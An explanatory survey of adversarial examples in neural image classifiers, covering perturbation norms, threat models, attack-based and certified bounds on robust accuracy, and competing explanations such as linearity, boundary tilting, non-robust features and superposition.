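# Adversarial attacks on neural classifiers and certified robustness by randomised smoothing: what the guarantees do and do not cover

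## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but gives it a different label after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Since the early 2010s, some researchers have written attacks, which are algorithms that search for harmful changes, and used them to measure how weak a classifier is. Others have tried to prove that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. For large image classifiers, a leading method of proof is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld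 and Kolter, 2019) described it as the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three intensities per pixel, so the input is a vector x with 150,528 coordinates. Each coordinate ranges from 0 (off) to 1 (full intensity). Image files usually store 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255.

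The network turns this vector into one score per class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as Z(x). A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

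A loss function measures how badly the output fits a given class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log F(x)ᵧ, which is 0.42 in the example if the first class is correct and rises without limit as the probability of the correct class falls towards zero. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead. Each entry of the resulting gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one input coordinate increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes all 150,528 entries in one pass. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate by the same fixed amount, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.

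### What counts as adversarial

The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines x′ as an adversarial example for a model f at the input x when d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where d is some measure of distance and ε is a small positive number. This definition does not refer to the correct label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the other common definition, which requires the prediction on x′ to differ from the correct class. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels x correctly. When it labels x incorrectly, a small change that corrects the mistake is adversarial only under the first definition. A classifier can also give the same wrong label to every input near x, so robustness figures usually count an input as robust only if the classifier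 labels it correctly to begin with.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks, respectively.

Both are forms of evasion, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the data before training so that the model learns the wrong thing. A guarantee that predictions stay constant near an input can also hold for a poisoned model, but it doesn't show that those predictions are correct.

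Two groups share credit for discovering adversarial examples. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade several widely used kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and neural networks, and proposed that designers use the method to test a system before relying on it. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that deep image classifiers have the same weakness, and that the change needed is often too small to see. Carlini and Wagner credit only Szegedy's group with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification, while Cohen and colleagues cite both groups.

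### How large is a small change?

The perturbation is δ = x′ − x. Most papers measure its size with one of three norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that change (for colour images, Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels instead). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

These norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Moving one coordinate from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ0 size of 1, an ℓ2 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 1. Moving 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 each, about two and a half levels, also gives an ℓ2 size of 1, but the ℓ0 size is now 10,000 and the ℓ∞ size 0.01. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates of a 224 × 224 image, it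 comes to about two thirds of a level each. An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 that uses its full allowance on every coordinate of such an image has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. A reader therefore needs to know the norm to interpret a claim such as "robust at 0.5".

None of the norms measures what a person sees. Carlini and Wagner say as much, and use the three because earlier work did.

### The threat model

A claim of robustness is always relative to an attacker, whom the threat model describes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) divides its threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, a division that works well in general. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as any wrong answer. Knowledge is what the attacker can inspect. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make, normally limited by a perturbation budget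 ε, the largest size allowed in a chosen norm.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Carlini and Wagner justify assuming white-box access by pointing out that an attacker can query a hidden model, train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. A proof of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, so it does not depend on what the attacker knows.

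The meaning of "robust" depends on the attacker's capabilities. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models against geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and shifts of artistic style, with black-box access and no limit on the size of the change. Larger models were more robust in these tests, but the results don't show how robust the same models are to an attacker who has the gradient and may change each coordinate by one level.

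Undefended classifiers label few attacked images correctly. CLIP, a widely used model trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies a picture by matching it to written labels. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which proposes a defence for CLIP, reports that the large version, CLIP-L/14, without the defence labels 83.7% of clean images correctly across a group of general image datasets, but only 4.0% after an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The attack was ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers do not do much better. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used a fourth norm, ℓ1, which is the sum of the absolute changes. With a budget of 20, enough to switch twenty coordinates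 from 0 to 1, their three attacks fooled between 86% and 90% of the images that a standard ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. When they also limited the change in each coordinate to 4/255, the success rate of the strongest version of one attack fell only from 89% to 85%.

Some defences help, and the best known is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report the accuracy of four strong ImageNet classifiers trained this way. The best of them, a Swin-L, scores 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. It loses more than a fifth of its correct answers under attack, though this is far from a collapse.

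The same study shows that robustness, in the sense of stable predictions within a small ball around ordinary photographs, is a narrower property than classifying images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images built to make a given model disagree with another, that model predicted a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority vote of other people predicted it about 86% of the time.

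### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. There are too many perturbations to try them all, so nobody measures robust accuracy directly on a large network. Researchers have to bound it from above or below instead.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with this many steps, did not find one. A better attack can only lower the bound. Reznik and colleagues, for example, report that their adversarially trained ResNet-101 scores 46.5% against a hundred steps of PGD and 42.2% against AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, on the same 1,000 images and with the same budget. The PGD figure therefore overestimates the network's robust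 accuracy on those images by at least four points.

Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone is not enough to tell which. This makes the vision-language results of Fox and colleagues hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, fell from 87.4% to 79.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its image encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, the same design that collapsed as a classifier at one eighth of that budget. Answering questions may be a more robust task than classification. The scoring may also have hidden some errors, since it accepted any answer that contained a correct one, or the attack may have missed many adversarial examples. The 79.0% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is compatible with all three explanations.

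Comparisons of robustness also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. Each input has a smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and plotting the share of inputs for which this perturbation is larger than ε gives a curve for each model. These curves can cross, so the more robust model at one budget may be the less robust at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

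A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction on a particular input stays constant throughout a ball of stated radius around it. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the fraction of test inputs with a correct prediction and a certificate of radius at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 of the 100 images in a test set. An attack with budget ε fools it on 30 of those 80 (an attack success rate of 37.5%, since that measure conventionally excludes images that were misclassified from the start). The attack leaves 50 images correctly classified, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a certification method proves that 35 of the correct predictions cannot change within the same budget, robust accuracy is at least 35%. The other 15 of those 50 images have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof that none exists,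 so robust accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 50%. The two bounds can be combined only if they concern the same classifier, norm and budget. If an image is both successfully attacked and certified, then the proof, the attack or the bookkeeping contains an error.

That last remark assumes that the certification method is sound, meaning that it never issues a certificate when a successful attack exists within the radius. A method is complete if it always issues a certificate when no such attack exists. A guarantee requires soundness, because an unsound method does not give a valid lower bound. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a method that never issues a certificate is also sound. A sound but incomplete method still gives a lower bound, but it fails to certify some images that are safe.

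Conservative certification methods are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify an image that is robust. Suppose an image's correct class is i, and let its margin over a rival class j be the difference between their logits, Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ⱼ. If the smallest value of this margin over all permitted δ is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the label. An exact method computes that smallest value, while a conservative method computes a lower bound that is easier to obtain. If the lower bound is positive for every rival, the image is certified. If it is negative for any rival, the true minimum may be on either side of zero, so the method cannot certify the image.

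Exact verification would close the gap between 35 and 50, but it has been hard to scale. Most exact methods deal with networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Any unit whose input could take either sign somewhere in the ball splits the problem into two cases. Twenty such units allow about a million combinations, and large networks have far more units than that. Good solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but the problem is NP-hard, as Anderson and colleagues note, so no known algorithm escapes exponential growth in the worst case. In their 2022 survey, they report that one exact formulation can handle networks of up to about 100,000 neurons. Cohen and colleagues cited the same size in 2019, and added that networks that large could be verified only if they had been trained in a way that limits what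 they can express. Conservative bounds scale to larger networks. Randomised smoothing does not depend on the network's internals, because it needs only the base classifier's answers on noisy inputs.

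## Why does following the gradient produce adversarial examples?

An attacker who follows the gradient does far more damage than random noise of the same size. This is in large part because an image has thousands of coordinates, and the attacker can make all of them push the classifier's score in the same direction, so their effects add up. Researchers still disagree about whether this also explains why classifiers have adversarial examples at all.

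### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues, who had earlier reported that deep networks have such examples, had suggested almost the opposite, that the cause was extreme nonlinearity and that the examples might lie in pockets of very low probability, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals.

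Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the vector of weights, the score of an input x is w·x, and in the simplest case the sign of the score decides between two classes. A perturbation δ changes the score to

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every term of w·δ is then positive, and the score rises by

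w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average magnitude of a weight. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is ε whether the image has a hundred coordinates or a hundred thousand, but the rise in the score is proportional to n as long as m stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so it has 3,072 coordinates. If each weight has magnitude 1/√3072, about 0.018, and each coordinate moves by 8/255, about 0.031, then each coordinate shifts the score by less than 0.0006. These shifts add up to about 1.74 if they all have the same sign, but if their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.03. The aligned change therefore shifts the score about √3072, or 55, times as much, although both changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the clean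 score is typically no larger than 1, so an aligned shift of 1.74 would usually reverse its sign, while a random shift of 0.03 rarely would.

A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss is approximately linear in the input. Write J(x, y) for the loss on input x with correct class y. Then

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y)·δ

The gradient has taken the place of the weight vector, so the same reasoning gives the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget:

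δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the fast gradient sign method to work on deep networks because engineers design networks to be easy to train, which in practice means close to linear. ReLU units are piecewise linear, and so are maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid networks, whose units follow an S-shaped curve, need careful tuning to keep the units mostly on the straighter part of the curve.

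The method did work. The main tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits:

| Model | Benchmark | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

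The ε for CIFAR-10 applies to rescaled pixel values, so it is not comparable with the ε values quoted elsewhere for that benchmark. The MNIST ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white, and a person can easily see a change that large. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits. That is reasonable, but the MNIST results therefore do not show failure under invisible changes. Their evidence for such failure is a demonstration on ImageNet, where a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the classification given by GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network.

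The RBF network behaves much less like a linear function than the other models in the table, because its units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. The attack still fooled it more than half the time, but its confidence in those wrong answers was close to zero, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for the linear explanation. They also found that deeper RBF networks were hard to train, which is why this kind of resistance has had little practical use.

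Three further experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues give evidence about the shape of the regions where adversarial examples lie. When they moved an MNIST image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong answers persisted over a wide, unbroken range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. Averaging several networks did not help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples built against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of examples built against only one member. They also trained a maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-sign examples, while adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise almost never lines up with the gradient, so even extensive training on it may not expose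 a network to the changes an attacker would choose.

The linear explanation also predicts that different models will make the same mistakes, since models trained on the same task should learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that fooled a deep maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. These figures fit the prediction, but they also fit the idea that all the models had learned the same patterns from the data, whether or not they used those patterns linearly.

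### How fast the loss rises, and how this depends on image size

The gradient sign is the best direction only for an ℓ∞ budget. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule. To first order, meaning with the loss replaced by its linear approximation, the largest increase that a perturbation of size ε can cause is

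ε × ‖∇ₓL‖*

where L is the loss and ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of size at most 1. For an ℓp budget it is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, the gradient of the loss is (3, −4), and ε is 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, the attacker moves by (0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by 0.7, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the best move is along the gradient, (0.06, −0.08), and the loss rises by 0.5. Under an ℓ1 constraint, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope, moving by (0, −0.1), and the loss rises by 0.4.

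The loss can rise without changing the predicted label. For example, doubling all of a network's logits changes the cross-entropy and its gradient but leaves every prediction the same. The lemma therefore describes how quickly the attacker raises the loss, while the margin between the logits determines how much progress the attacker needs to change the label.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct the dependence on dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight fixed, so their score shift grew in proportion to d, the number of coordinates. In real networks, the standard initialisation draws each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the layer's number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. A typical weight then has a magnitude of order 1/√d, and the shift grows as d × 1/√d = √d. The worked example above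 has weights of this size, which is why its aligned shift equals ε√3072.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d rule holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The rule also applies to ℓ2 attacks if the ℓ2 budget grows with the image to keep the typical change per pixel constant. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this rule an untrained network for the larger images would have seven times the first-order vulnerability. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, which is only approximately true. It does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections skip layers.

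Training changes the weights, so the theorem alone can't establish what happens in a trained classifier. The same group first trained many convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training at different strengths. They attacked each network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one level. Plotted by vulnerability against the average size of the loss gradient, the networks fell close to a single curve, whatever the training method. Gradient size therefore predicted vulnerability very well at that budget, even for an attack that takes many steps.

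They then enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but after ordinary training the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, with enough of it, removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. An experiment with high-resolution photographs shrunk to various sizes showed much the same dependence on dimension.

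The budget in the enlargement experiment was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one 8-bit intensity level. A linear approximation is most accurate over such short distances, so these results are strong evidence about the gradient near an image but weaker evidence about what happens at a budget of 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the loss gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √d. They suggest that away from the training images a network may tend to recover the gradient properties it had at initialisation.

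### Theorems about random networks

If that suggestion is right, networks with random weights are more than a mathematical convenience. In 2020 Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved that random fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth, with each layer narrower than the one before, have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d from an input x, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that gradient flow, which follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, finds these examples. In 2021 Bartlett and colleagues replaced the narrowing requirement with a much milder condition on width and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Montanari and Wu removed the width condition in 2023.

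None of these results covered convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Daniely (2025) extended them to such networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, using a geometric argument that does not use gradients. Daniely considers all the rotated versions of an input, where a rotation mixes the channels at each position. If the network's activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), then negating the input negates the output, so at least half of the rotated versions get an output of zero or more and at least half get zero or less. In high dimension, any set that contains half of the rotations comes very close to almost all of the others, so nearly every rotated version has a near neighbour with the opposite sign. Because the distribution of the random weights favours no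 direction, the original input is no different from its rotated versions and very probably has such a neighbour too. A second theorem extends the result to ReLU networks of constant depth.

The argument proves that adversarial examples exist but does not show how to find them. Its bound depends on the number of channels at each position, so it is informative for inputs with many channels but of little use for a colour image, which has three.

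Daniely and Mehalel (2026) returned to gradient steps in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They fix an input whose coordinates are all at most 1 in magnitude and draw the weights of a convolutional network at random. With probability at least 95%, one gradient step changes the sign of the output, and the ℓ2 length of the step is bounded by a constant that does not grow with the number of coordinates. An input with d coordinates that are mostly not close to zero has a length of order √d, so the relative size of the step is of order 1/√d. No attack can in general improve on this by more than a constant factor, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of that relative size.

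The core of the proof is short. Let H(x) be the network's output, whose sign is the predicted class. Daniely and Mehalel show that for suitable constants a and C, each of these statements holds with high probability:

- The output is not large: |H(x)| ≤ a.
- The gradient is not small: ‖∇H(x)‖ ≥ C.
- The gradient changes little nearby: ‖∇H(x′) − ∇H(x)‖ ≤ C/3 for every x′ within a distance of 2a/C from x.

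Together, the bounds on the gradient imply that its length is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout the ball of radius 2a/C. Suppose the output is positive. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. The output was at most a, so it is now negative. This argument covers gradient flow. The full proof covers a single straight step, which works because the gradient hardly changes within the ball.

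That near-constancy is a precise form of local linearity, so the theorem confirms the linear explanation for the networks it covers. Those networks are untrained and must have smooth activation functions. This excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. The depth must be constant, and the number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer. The number of channels must also grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, a condition that three colour channels cannot meet as images get larger. A more basic limitation is that a random network's labels are arbitrary. The theorem shows that these labels are easy to change, but leaves open whether training could make them more robust.

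### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

The experiments and theorems so far support the claim that the gradient finds adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also made a causal claim, that linear behaviour in high-dimensional space is sufficient to produce them. Finding adversarial examples with the gradient doesn't establish this, because a search method can work regardless of what caused the things it finds. The causal claim could also hold where the gradient fails to find adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker, but the adversarial examples remain.

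Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the first step of the causal claim. The shift w·δ grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but the score w·x may too, in which case the extra coordinates give the attacker no advantage.

They tested this by training a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, first at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200. This kind of classifier looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits, they needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool with an equally visible change.

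This seems to contradict the enlargement experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which vulnerability grew with image size. The difference probably comes from how the weights scale with dimension. A support vector machine penalises large weights, so when a pixel is replaced by k identical copies, it minimises the penalty by giving each copy 1/k of the original weight. The sum of the weights' magnitudes stays the same, and so does the largest change in score an attacker can cause. A neural network starts with random weights that shrink only as 1/√d, too slowly to keep that sum constant, and ordinary training seems to leave much of the excess in place. Strong adversarial training removes it, which fits the finding that vulnerability then no longer depends on dimension. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that high dimension need not make a classifier vulnerable, though it does when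 the weights do not shrink fast enough.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Both classes consisted of 100 × 100 images with random noise in the left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Starting from an image with a black right half, an attacker who follows the gradient has to turn that half grey to reach the boundary and white to get a confident wrong answer, at which point a person would agree with the new label. The problem is artificial, but it shows that linearity and high dimension (10,000 here) are not enough on their own to produce adversarial examples.

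Tanay and Griffin offer an alternative, geometric explanation. Real images hardly vary along some directions in the space of possible images. A class boundary can tilt towards such a direction, and so come closer to all the real images, without changing how it labels them. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and a millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but cuts the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth.

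To see whether training produces such boundaries, they varied the strength of the penalty on large weights in a classifier separating 3s from 7s. At the strongest of seven settings, the boundary was tilted about 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid classifier's boundary, and at the weakest, about 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. As the classifier began to overfit the training data, the perturbations needed to fool it became smaller and came to look like random noise, as they do for deep networks on photographs. With a strong penalty, the perturbations were easy to see and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7.

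Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that adversarial examples in deep networks likewise come from overfitting, through some nonlinear equivalent of tilting, but their experiments use only linear classifiers. Penalising the weights is also not an easy cure, because it restrains the tilt only if the weights act on the pixels directly. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel to a standard range before training, the penalty that gave the best accuracy produced a test error of 1.2%, but the boundary still tilted by about 85 degrees.

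Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether deep networks are linear where the explanation needs them to be. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to another. They ran it on lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to versions that the fast gradient sign method had altered enough to change the predicted label, and on lines of equal length in random directions.

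The straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, whereas it would have stayed within one if the network were linear between the two images. The adversarial lines were also denser in pieces than the random ones. On one of the two benchmarks, the median ratio of adversarial to random density for normally trained networks was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Many small pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients further along the line and found an average relative error of more than 250%.

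The linear approximation is therefore poor over these distances, but the gradient can still guide the attack. The attack needs only that the loss keep rising in one chosen direction, and a gradient with thousands of entries can change greatly while its component in that direction stays positive.

They also found that networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines, so they were closer to linear than ordinary networks. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that linearity causes the weakness, because the robust networks should then have been easier to fool.

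The difficulty goes away if a classifier's vulnerability depends on the ratio of its margin to its slope rather than on linearity. Suppose that near some image the margin M between the correct class and its rival changes linearly with gradient g. The label then survives every ℓ∞ change smaller than M/‖g‖₁, an estimate that is accurate because the margin is linear. In the worked example with 3,072 weights, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is about 55, so a score of 0.5 survives changes of up to 0.009, a little over two pixel levels. A linear function with the same margin and a tenth of the slope would survive changes ten times as large.

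### Patterns in the data or flaws in the network

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the data explain why ordinary training produces gradients that are so large compared with the margins. Images contain patterns, which they call non-robust features, that predict the correct class but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns, even if people cannot see them. In their definition, a feature gives each class a score. The feature is useful if its average score for the correct class is high enough, and robustly useful if the average stays high after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation of every input. A non-robust feature is useful but loses its usefulness under attack.

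Their best-known experiment trains a network on adversarial examples with the wrong labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The experimenter takes training images, uses PGD to push each towards another class, and labels it as that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still achieves non-trivial accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels. This happens even when the target is always the next class in the list, so that a network relying on the visible content of the training images would consistently give the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that also holds for real images.

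This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one network's weights. It also offers a natural explanation for why the same example fools different models, since they learn from the same data.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the converse. They built a training set meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on it yields some robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and measured 2.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the training set still contains non-robust features.

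Crawford and colleagues also argue that some adversarial examples, which they call adversarial bugs, do not use features of the data at all. To identify them, they trained four more networks with the same design and training procedure as the network under attack, but with different random starting weights. They then measured how far the average output of the four moved between the clean image and the attacked one, as a fraction of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a value near 0 means the attack exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network.

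For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs when the perturbation budget was small, while larger budgets mostly produced examples that changed the features. This suggests that exploiting a network's individual flaws can take a smaller perturbation than altering the patterns that all the networks share.

A second test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues created ordinary PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and another set designed not to fool the other networks. They then applied the mild random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The network still gave the ordinary examples their wrong target label 95.1% of the time. It gave the examples designed not to transfer their target label 3.9% of the time, and the original image's label 85.7% of the time. Crawford and colleagues also reproduced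 an earlier finding that a network trained on such non-transferable examples, with their target labels, does not learn to classify ordinary test images.

To separate bugs from features, the method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. Where they don't, a real feature that only one network had learned would look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect a continuous range between bugs and features rather than a sharp line.

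Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but if each input contains only a few features, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, but the interference is usually small because few features are active at once.

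An attacker can make the interference between overlapping features large. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and that the attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each contributes 0.005 to the target, so together they contribute 0.5. This is the same sum of small aligned terms as in the linear explanation, but over features instead of pixels. Superposition is therefore compatible with the gradient arithmetic and offers a reason for the steep slopes.

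Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 feature values into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of the time down to 10%, across 30 networks. The rarer the features, the more of them a network packed into each dimension, and the more vulnerable it became to an ℓ2 attack limited to 10% of the average input length, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

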